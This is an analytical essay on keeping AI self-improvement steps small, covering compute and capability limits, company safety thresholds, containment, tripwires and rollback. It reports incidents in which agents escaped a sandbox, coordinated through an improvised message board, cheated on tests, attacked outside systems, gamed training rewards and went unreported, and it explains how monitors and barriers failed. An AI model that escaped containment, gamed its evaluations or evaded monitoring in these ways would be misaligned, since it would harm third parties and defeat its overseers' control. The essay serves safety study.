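Suppose a laboratory can reach the same final capability in ten small steps or two large ones, and each step has a 20% chance of introducing a serious fault. After a small step, overseers catch 90% of faults in time, so the chance of a missed fault is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The chance of completing all ten steps without a missed fault is 0.98^10, or about 82%. After a large step, overseers catch only 50% of faults in time, so the chance of a missed fault is 10%, and the chance of completing both steps without one is 0.9^2, or 81%. The two plans are almost equally safe because the plan with large steps has fewer steps at which a fault can occur.

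That comparison assumes a large step is as likely to introduce a fault as a small one, which favors the second plan because a large step changes about five times as much. If a large step introduces a fault with probability 0.5, the second plan's chance falls to 0.75^2, or 56%.

| Plan | Chance of a fault in each step | Share of faults caught | Chance of no missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small steps | 0.2 | 90% | 82% |
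| Ten small steps | 0.2 | 80% | 66% |
| Two large steps | 0.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Two large steps | 0.5 | 50% | 56% |
| Two large steps | 0.5 | 81% | 82% |
| A hundred tiny steps | 0.2 | 90% | 13% |
| A hundred tiny steps | 0.02 | 90% | 82% |

Dividing the work into smaller steps makes it safer only if those steps bring proportionally fewer faults or make the faults easier to catch. If each of a hundred tiny steps carried the same risk as a small one, at least one missed fault would be nearly certain.

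The answer therefore depends on how much the chance of a serious fault rises with the size of a step, and how much the share of faults that overseers catch falls as the capability gap grows. Nobody has measured either well. Laboratories can count the faults they find, but to work out the share they catch, they also need to know how many they miss. They could plant faults and see how many the overseers catch, although this tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Without good measurements of both quantities, a laboratory has no good basis for claiming that a large step is as safe as several small ones.

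The example also assumes that faults, and failures to catch them, are independent, which is probably wrong. Suppose the laboratory adds a second overseer that also catches 90% of faults. If the two overseers miss faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both, and the chance of completing ten small steps without a missed fault rises from 82% to 98%. If both are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, the chance stays at 82%.

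Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that evidence of safety can look much stronger than it is. Ten papers that each suggest a successor is safe may together provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave. They expect such overlap to be common when AI agents do the research, because the agents share training data and often weights.

Missed faults can also affect later steps. If overseers miss a fault in the second of ten steps, the faulty system may help build and check the next eight, and the overseers may no longer catch 90% of faults.

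## Limiting how far one step can go

If small steps are safer, a laboratory needs a rule that keeps them small. It can limit the inputs to a successor, such as training compute or effective compute, or the successor's capability. It can also set a minimum time between successors, require human approval for research decisions, or forbid a system from changing certain parts of itself. Developers can measure some inputs accurately, but those inputs are poor predictors of the capability gain, which is itself hard to measure.

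### Training compute

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast training compute grows. A company can enforce such a limit through the software that assigns jobs to its chips, because it knows roughly how much computation a large run will use before the run starts. An inspector could check the records of those jobs. The company would know if it had passed the limit, unless AI agents with access to the chips could start runs that nobody logged.

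A limit on training compute fails when better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Suppose a company must repeat its full safety tests whenever training compute has risen fourfold. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold between tests, effective compute rises fortyfold (4 × 10). Under the rough relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, a fourfold rise in effective compute adds about 9 points on Epoch AI's index, and a fortyfold rise adds about 24. The second gain is larger than the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which were released more than a year apart.

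Self-improvement makes this failure worse because it speeds up algorithms without adding chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example. If training compute and efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute rises 9-fold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so effective compute rises 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The table applies the same arithmetic to different rules. It assumes training compute keeps tripling each year, so it quadruples in about 15 months.

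| Pace of progress | Rise in effective compute in six months | Rise by the time training compute quadruples | Time for effective compute to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 3 times | 16 times | 7.6 months |
| Twice the old rate | 9 times | 256 times | 3.8 months |
| Five times the old rate | 243 times | about a million times | 1.5 months |

Even at the old rate, the rule lets effective compute rise sixteenfold between tests. If a company kept its training runs the same size and relied on AI to find better algorithms, the rule would never require another test.

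As a freeze on training compute becomes less useful, it also sacrifices less progress. On a log scale, growth in training compute accounts for half of all progress at the old rate, but only a quarter when progress is twice as fast. The freeze is still worth having because it prevents the jump from a much larger training run, which may explain part of the rise at Claude Mythos Preview.

### Effective compute and the old test intervals

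Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute, which avoids the fortyfold error in principle. From October 2024, the company had to repeat its comprehensive tests after effective compute rose fourfold or after six months of improvements made since the main training run had accumulated. Anthropic had lengthened the time limit from three months because frequent testing was making the tests less thorough.

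A rule of this kind adapts to faster research, as the last column of the table shows. At the old rate, the six-month limit comes first. At double the pace, effective compute quadruples after 3.8 months, so the tests come sooner without anyone rewriting the policy. With only the six-month limit, a year of progress at the old rate would pass between tests, and effective compute would grow 9-fold instead of 3-fold.

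Developers cannot measure efficiency directly, so they estimate it by comparing models. The estimate depends on which abilities they compare and at what scale. Suppose a company believes that efficiency triples each year and tests every 7.6 months, but efficiency is really rising tenfold each year. Effective compute then grows about 8.6-fold between tests. That is twice the intended step, though this schedule still limits steps far better than one based on training compute alone.

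A careful company would use the highest plausible estimate of efficiency growth. If it assumed a tenfold yearly rise, it would test every 4.9 months. If efficiency were only tripling, each round of tests would cover a rise of about 2.5 times, and the company would have run roughly one extra round a year. That seems a small burden, at least while the plausible range is no wider than threefold to tenfold.

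Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold safety buffer. A buffer is meant to make a company prepare while its models are still some way below a dangerous level, so that the next model cannot pass that level before anyone tests it. A sixfold buffer is enough if effective compute rises threefold between tests, but not if it rises ninefold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. That was probably true, but a company that sets no buffer still relies on the next gain being smaller than the distance to the dangerous level, without stating how small it needs to be.

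These rules no longer apply. The first policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A gain that nobody notices would therefore not trigger the separate analysis.

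### Measured capability

Ord's possible restrictions include monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. He worries that self-improvement will bring larger jumps in capability with each model release, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A limit on capability gains addresses that worry most directly.

To enforce such a limit, a company would save copies of a model at intervals during training, test each copy, and stop training when a score reached the limit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already includes part of this process. The company checks versions of a model after a run of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to see whether capability has risen materially. If the rise is large enough, the company runs fuller tests before an external release.

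Because of measurement error, enforcing a limit strictly means giving up much of the progress it permits. If the limit is 5 index points per step and the measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, a successor that has really gained 7 points will appear to be within the limit about 16% of the time. To catch 95% of the successors whose true gain is exactly 5 points, the company would have to set the cutoff at a measured gain of 1.7 points, giving up about two-thirds of the progress that the rule permits. Better measurement would therefore greatly benefit the company as well as its overseers.

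A capability index can be noisy, and it can miss the ability that matters. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two responses: using test methods that overcome sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. A model that was within the limit when training stopped can still exceed it later if it gets better tools or more time to think.

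A pause at a fixed capability level can also come too late. If one step takes a system from well below the level to well above it, the dangerous system is already running when the pause begins. The company therefore needs to forecast the system's capability before the run, and it should split the run or make it smaller if the upper end of the forecast passes the level.

### Calendar pace

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" in the period when the most extreme risks emerge, and automated research would speed up that period. The article also cites interviews with AI researchers suggesting that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. At 20 times, six months between tests would cover ten years of progress at the old rate.

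A waiting period between successors is easy to enforce and check because it needs only a calendar. But if research continues during the wait, each step gets larger, as it does with slow training runs. At double pace, each successor has 9 times the effective compute of the last if they come six months apart, and about 1.4 times if they come monthly.

Combining a step limit with a fixed time for testing works better. Suppose a company stops development for a month of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. At the old rate, each fourfold rise takes 7.6 months of development, so the company would spend about 12% of its time waiting. That share would rise to 21% if development went twice as fast, and to 40% if it went five times as fast. However good its AI researchers became, the company could take no more than one fourfold step a month, so overall progress could never exceed 7.6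 times the old rate.

The rule slows ordinary progress only a little but slows explosive progress a great deal, when people most need the time. That is also when the company has most to gain by shortening the tests. If it cut them to a week, the maximum pace would rise from 7.6 to about 33 times the old rate, and someone would have to judge whether a week was enough to understand a system four times further on. The rule should therefore set a minimum length for the tests as well as a maximum size for each step.

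### Research without human approval

In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer et al., 2025) discusses what meaningful approval would require.

They recommend four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the development work. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating those processes. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should quickly tell their home government about catastrophic risks that automated research reveals. They should also protect their AI software from theft by people or AI agents.

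None of the four safeguards directly limits how large a gain can be. The safeguard against misuse of compute matters most for step size, because without it the agents could get around a limit on training compute. Requiring developers to understand their own training also limits step size indirectly, since a company that complied would have to stop whenever its research got ahead of its understanding, though it would be hard to prove that this had happened.

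Limiting an AI's autonomy can also limit the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if people must do or properly approve a tenth of the work at human speed, research as a whole cannot go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the AI does the rest. It is clear in advance how much progress would be lost, which is true of few other limits.

The protection disappears once people approve work without reading it. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. If they spend as many hours on review as before, each line gets an eighth of the attention, but the log will still list a person's approval for every change. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI running them.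 A company that works this way can truthfully say that humans are in charge, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much they check.

A company can easily check that someone signed off on a change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. Planting known faults in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers reject would give some evidence. Reviewing every change in depth would lose most of the speed that AI brings, so it makes sense to reserve full review for changes to training, evaluation and permissions, and to review a sample of the rest.

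### The kinds of change a system may make

A company can limit what a system may change instead of how much it changes. The most detailed proposal of this type is a Chinese article from July 2026, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), which comes from an opinion column of the *Economic Observer*. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans because they regulate models by capability and catastrophic risk but leave the improvement loop itself intact. The article sorts development into five grades.

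| Grade | What the AI does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | None beyond existing rules |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Restricted resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audit |
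| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; joint international assessment of every experiment |

The grades come with four "gates" that limit a system's permission to modify itself and do original research, control its access to key resources, keep any single system from running every stage of its own improvement, and require human approval before a major change goes into use. The proposal also includes tamper-proof logs and liability insurance that rises with the grade.

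Separating the stages is the strongest idea here. If a separate system or team controls the tests, the company keeps a trustworthy measure of each gain, which every other limit requires. It also makes it harder for one misaligned system to corrupt all its successors, a danger that Ord raises. Separation causes some delay and duplicated work but should preserve most of the research speed.

The grades are less successful at limiting gains because they track autonomy instead of results. Optimisation towards a fixed goal is in the second-lowest grade, which requires only isolation and logging. But Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code is this kind of optimisation, and Mythos Preview made that code about 52 times faster. A similar gain in a full-sized training run would be an enormous step from a process the proposal treats as nearly routine.

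Developers can use access controls to enforce a ban on certain changes, and they can check logs for violations. But a permitted change can still have a forbidden effect. An agent barred from editing a model's weights can influence them if it is allowed to write the training data, and an agent barred from editing the tests can influence their results if it maintains the software that runs them. Whoever sets the permissions has to work out how each one could affect the finished successor.

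The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project that aims to develop practical thresholds for self-improvement, along with procedures for monitoring and escalation. When it announced the project, which has an initial grant of $875,000, the institute noted that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, begins its series with *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which covers how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

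It is sensible to set thresholds by configuration, because the same model is a much greater risk when it can start training runs and edit its own tests than when it suggests code to an engineer. A threshold based only on the model will be too strict in one case or too lax in the other. An inspector can also observe a configuration. The limit on the size of a gain is harder to set, because a company can know that a configuration is dangerous without knowing how large the next gain from it will be.

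### What the companies' thresholds oblige them to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for self-improvement in their safety policies. The duties that follow are quite different.

| Company and threshold | When a company reaches it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review of risk reports |
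| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of its 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially accelerated progress | Stronger security, and a safety case before external or high-risk internal use |
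| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security, and the same safety case |

Each of these policies sets a level of capability or a pace of progress at which duties begin, but a company that meets those duties may make the next step as large as it likes.

Anthropic's threshold has the most careful definition. Progress must be double its fastest earlier rate, measured over at least three model generations, and also twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, but the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is dispute over whether Anthropic has already crossed it.

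Crossing this threshold would not automatically slow Anthropic down. The company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in models of this kind and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it still has that lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information about competitors needed to tell whether either promise applies. In a close race between companies with uneven safety measures, neither would apply, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

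The company's reason is that a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. This is a reasonable argument about the risk to the world as a whole, but it provides no assurance about the size of any particular step at Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, adds that the earlier commitments were never as binding as many people thought, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise them if competitors did not make similar ones.

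OpenAI's Critical threshold has the strongest consequence, since it stops development, but its condition on pace would be met late. In OpenAI's example, a generation of progress, such as that from its reasoning model o1 to o3, takes four weeks, and this pace has to last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations before it met the condition. A company that progressed 4.5 times as fast as in 2024 would never meet it, although it would make four and a half years of progress each year.

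The other route to the threshold is a superhuman research agent, which is meant to give earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not explained how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman in narrow ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the response to Critical capabilities is also unsettled. The halt lasts until OpenAI specifies the safeguards it needs, so OpenAI decides when the halt begins and what will end it.

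The High threshold for self-improvement does little to slow developers. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it. The specific duty that comes with a High rating is to secure the model against theft, which protects against other people's use of it but does not affect how much better OpenAI's next model will be.

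Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model that reaches either threshold needs better security, but the company may keep developing it without the other safeguards. Unusually, the check comes before the company uses the model for high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research, when it must have a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

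The check therefore comes when a successor is about to join the improvement loop. This is a good place for it, because a company could train a far more capable model under this rule but could not set it to work on the next one without a review. The trigger is weak because "substantially accelerating from historical rates" has no number attached. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

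Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below the main ones, to warn that a model may reach the next level before it is assessed again. Its policy allows, but does not require, more frequent testing if progress is fast enough to use up the safety margin. This comes closer to planning for the size of the next gain than anything at the other two companies, but the policy sets no formula for the margin.

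### What a slowdown cost OpenAI

OpenAI has already tried slowing down because of cybersecurity concerns. In early August 2026, after tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in a model called Astra. It had rated no earlier model above High. The company was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

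OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. It stopped many Astra workloads until they met new security standards, though some continued under those standards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release.

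This shows that a leading company can slow down by itself, which the Chinese proposal had said in July that none had yet done. The two-week pause caused a modest loss of progress. If effective compute was growing 81-fold a year and the pause had stopped all progress, OpenAI would have given up a rise of about 18% in effective compute. The loss from the pause alone was probably smaller, since other research continued, but the total loss was probably larger once the delayed runs and the engineering work are included. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research".

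Monitoring continually uses compute. OpenAI puts the amount at about 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, the company can therefore run about a sixth fewer AI workers. Under Tadepalli's formula, in which labour has a weight of 0.55, software progress would slow by about 10% if AI did all the labour. This slowdown is small compared with the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

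The episode is less encouraging about detection, because OpenAI recognised a possible Critical model only after training it far enough to have the ability. The limit governed what happened next, but it did not keep the step small. Hacking is also easier to test than research ability, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A company that overshot a self-improvement threshold would have less clear evidence, and might already have a successor working on the next model.

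### Who decides that a company has passed a limit

Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and they lose time and money if they decide they have. Outside groups tested the claims about biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that none had tested self-improvement. Anthropic requires a full outside review if a risk report covers a model past its threshold and leaves out information readers would need. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the decision.

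An outside evaluator could confirm limits on chip use, waiting periods and access permissions with little dispute, because the records are hard to misread if they are complete. Estimating effective compute and capability takes judgement, and two competent evaluators' estimates may differ by a factor of two. A company would do best to limit effective compute to keep steps small, and also to limit training compute and permissions, because those limits hold even when the estimates are wrong.

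The burden of proof matters as much as the limit itself. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. The same standard for step size would require a company to stop for tests whenever the upper end of its estimate of a step's size passed the limit. Some of those stops would be unnecessary. If testing took a month and progress were at double the old rate, each unnecessary stop would lose two months of progress at the old rate, but skipping a necessary one could put an unexamined successor in charge of the next step.

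## Containing a system whose abilities are not yet known

If a laboratory fails to limit the size of a capability gain, it may have a successor system of unknown ability running on its own computers. Containment is meant to prevent harm while people find out what the successor can do. The laboratory can cut the successor off from networks, restrict its outputs, halt it when it crosses a preset threshold, secure its weights, and keep a copy of the previous system to return to.

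### Bostrom's methods and their cost

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "capability control" for measures that restrict what a system can do without changing its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises these measures. Boxing minimises contact between the system and the outside world. Stunting limits the system's abilities, for instance by withholding information from it. A tripwire secretly tests the system and shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. Developers can add a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that would expose a system's bad motives if the system took it.

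The classic objection to isolation is that a system has to interact with the world to be useful, so isolating it for safety makes it less useful. Even small interactions are also hard to eliminate. Stunting has a similar problem, because a system limited enough to be safe may not be worth running. A strong system may also infer a great deal from very little information.

Researchers build the useful output of a self-improvement process into the next system. If a contained system may only answer yes or no, a thousand answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Researchers could use those answers to choose which of their own ideas to try, but could not get a new training program from them. Code and training data carry far more information, and isolating the system that produced them does not protect its successor from faults in them, so somebody has to check all of the output.

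The reading guide also notes that these methods seem only to delay a superintelligence, while a less careful developer may release an unconstrained one. The delay is still useful to a laboratory that has overshot a step, because it gives the laboratory time to test the successor inside the enclosure.

*Option control* argues that pessimism about boxing has led researchers to neglect restrictions on AI at or slightly above human level. The criticism is fair, since a laboratory that improves its AI in small steps will reach such systems first. But after an unmeasured gain, the laboratory can't be sure that the new system is still in that range.

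### Designing a barrier for an unknown ability

Engineers design a barrier for an assumed level of ability, but here the actual level is unknown. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that its controls balanced security and utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The company provided controlled access to web browsing and software packages because some tasks needed them.

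Testing makes the containment problem worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that a model is safety-tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". To measure a model's full hacking ability, Anthropic and OpenAI switch off the safeguards included in the models their customers use. Containment therefore matters most during testing, before the model's abilities are known.

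Extra layers help, but a large capability gain can weaken all of them at once. If an enclosure has three independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failing against the current model, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If the successor is capable enough to raise each chance to 50%, all three fail 12.5% of the time, 125 times as often. Barriers that depend less on the system's skill, such as a computer with no physical network connection, are therefore especially valuable. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such "air-gapped" networks for some automated AI research.

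### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents acted outside their intended scope. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly.

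The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests by finding the solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, but the agents were able to find and combine flaws that nobody had known about. They also pooled their discoveries, so they could do more together than any one of them could alone. A barrier adequate for a single agent could therefore fail against many.

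People also missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp their significance. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that it could continue. OpenAI took the affected service offline on July 5, then resumed hacking tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access.

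OpenAI had also switched off its existing monitoring of models' written reasoning for these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Better human decisions could have prevented or shortened the attack, even though the sandbox was too weak to contain the models.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but an outside review might have found more.

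OpenAI also could not count on the agents to raise an alarm. Some refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting the company, and none did.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Internet access was open because Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access.

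Claude reached those systems because of human error and had no barrier to overcome. It also used basic techniques against its targets, so the incidents required much less ability than the attack on Hugging Face. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after closer study found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models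 did so about 30% of the time.

One internal research model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. But when researchers reran it from various points in the original session, it usually continued. That it stopped once is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A case from January, which its first search missed, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so even a less capable model could cause harm through an open connection. A limit on capability gains would not have closed that connection.

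Anthropic's mistake was easier to prevent than OpenAI's sandbox failure. A tester can check whether a supposedly sealed environment has internet access without knowing how capable the model is. It is much harder to find out whether the environment would withstand a capable attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify isolation before every hacking evaluation, state clearly what is out of bounds, and confirm that each task is solvable.

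Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This takes many attempts, because 50 trial runs would probably miss a way out that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding. With 1,200 runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%, and with 141,000, at least one success is almost certain. If agents can communicate, one that finds a way out may enable all the others to escape.

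Testers sometimes leave a system connected to the internet on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The testers had accepted the risk Bostrom describes in his objection, because isolation would have made the test less realistic.

### Tripwires that stop a run

The June 27 alert shows why a tripwire has to do more than notify someone. Responders found the source of the activity and let it continue. In Bostrom's version, triggering the tripwire shuts the system down, and it stays off until someone has a reason to restart it.

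For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's new classifier detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That prevents a hurried responder from approving a run because its danger is unclear.

Automatic halts will stop some harmless work. If one run in a thousand sets off a false alarm, a company doing 141,000 runs will have to inspect or repeat about 141 of them. This costs little when the runs are short tests. Stopping a training run on thousands of chips costs much more, so managers will be more tempted to override the halt when the system is most valuable.

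A tripwire should also depend on something the model cannot explain away. Anthropic tested monitors that read Claude's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An unexpected outside connection from a sealed environment should stop a run whatever the model writes about it. Training could also reward a model for avoiding detection, and Anthropic modified its classifier to reduce that incentive.

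An off switch is of little use while the people who control it don't know they need it. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought people might need only to pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down a power station. OpenAI could have stopped its evaluations at any time. But agents first reached the internet in late May, and the company did not connect their activity to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

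### Why containment must come before the end of training

A superintelligent system may have such a large advantage over people that they can no longer constrain it, according to a summary of Bostrom's argument published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A laboratory that does not know how large the next capability gain will be therefore cannot wait until the system nears that level to contain it.

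Present training methods give a more immediate reason to contain a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model already runs programs and uses tools while its abilities are growing. On May 8, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent in training tried unsuccessfully to get around its internet restrictions because it could not otherwise finish a task. If a laboratory builds its enclosure only for the final tests, a nearly finished successor may already have spent weeks acting outside it.

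Flaws in containment can also change what a model learns. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. In some cases, training rewarded the cheating. The company could repair the flaw in its infrastructure, but the model still tended to look for others, and its agents soon rebuilt the message board.

A laboratory has to start securing a model's weights during training, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the laboratory's restrictions. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each taking one byte of storage. If the laboratory limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, copying all the weights would take 1,000 days, or 100 days if an attacker could compress them tenfold. The limit helps even if nobody knows how capable the model is, as long as the model cannot change or evade it.

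Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. These controls make the weights harder to steal, but a model can do harm while its weights stay in place, because its agents need only a connection to act through.

### Returning to the predecessor

A laboratory can undo a bad change to a model if it keeps copies of earlier versions. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its training rewards and writing notes to an imagined reviewer. The company returned to a version from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the training tasks and resumed training. It lost only three days of training because it had caught the problem early.

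Restoring old weights does not undo what a model has done elsewhere. OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and Claude's package ran on other people's computers. Deleting the models could not reverse either event. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might continue to operate outside their developers' infrastructure. If a successor has left a working copy of itself there, that copy will still be running after the laboratory restores the predecessor.

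Resuming work safely requires both a trusted model and a clean environment. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a shared system but kept using the same model, and that failed. Replacing the model did not remove the danger either. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared system and used it to regain administrator access.

The laboratory also needs to know where every copy of the successor is. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and locking down its weights. But on July 29, the company found and shut down another version. Until a laboratory has accounted for every copy, it cannot be confident that going back to the predecessor has removed the successor from use.

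The predecessor must also be trustworthy. If a fault developed gradually, the most recent saved version may already contain it, so the laboratory needs copies from several points in training. It should also keep the old code, data and tests where the successor cannot alter them. Otherwise the restored predecessor could resume work with tools the successor had changed.

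## Proving a change safe before making it

The most demanding way to handle a gain of unknown size is to let a system change itself only after a proof that the change is safe. A valid proof holds whether the successor is one per cent better or a hundred times better, so this method does not depend on measuring the gain, as a limit on step size does. Nor does it require an enclosure stronger than the system inside it. The people who check the proof can be less capable than the system that wrote it, because a short program can verify each line.

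### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. (The later Darwin Gödel Machine borrows the name but tests its changes instead of proving them.)

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, what resources computation uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. They also define utility, typically as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

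The proof searcher generates pairs, each with a candidate program that would rewrite the machine and a proof in progress. It can lengthen a proof only by quoting an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so every step is valid. It then checks whether the last line states that running the candidate now gives higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is. If so, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

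Leaving the machine as it is means continuing the search, so the comparison accounts for any better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine does not accept a small improvement if waiting is worth more.

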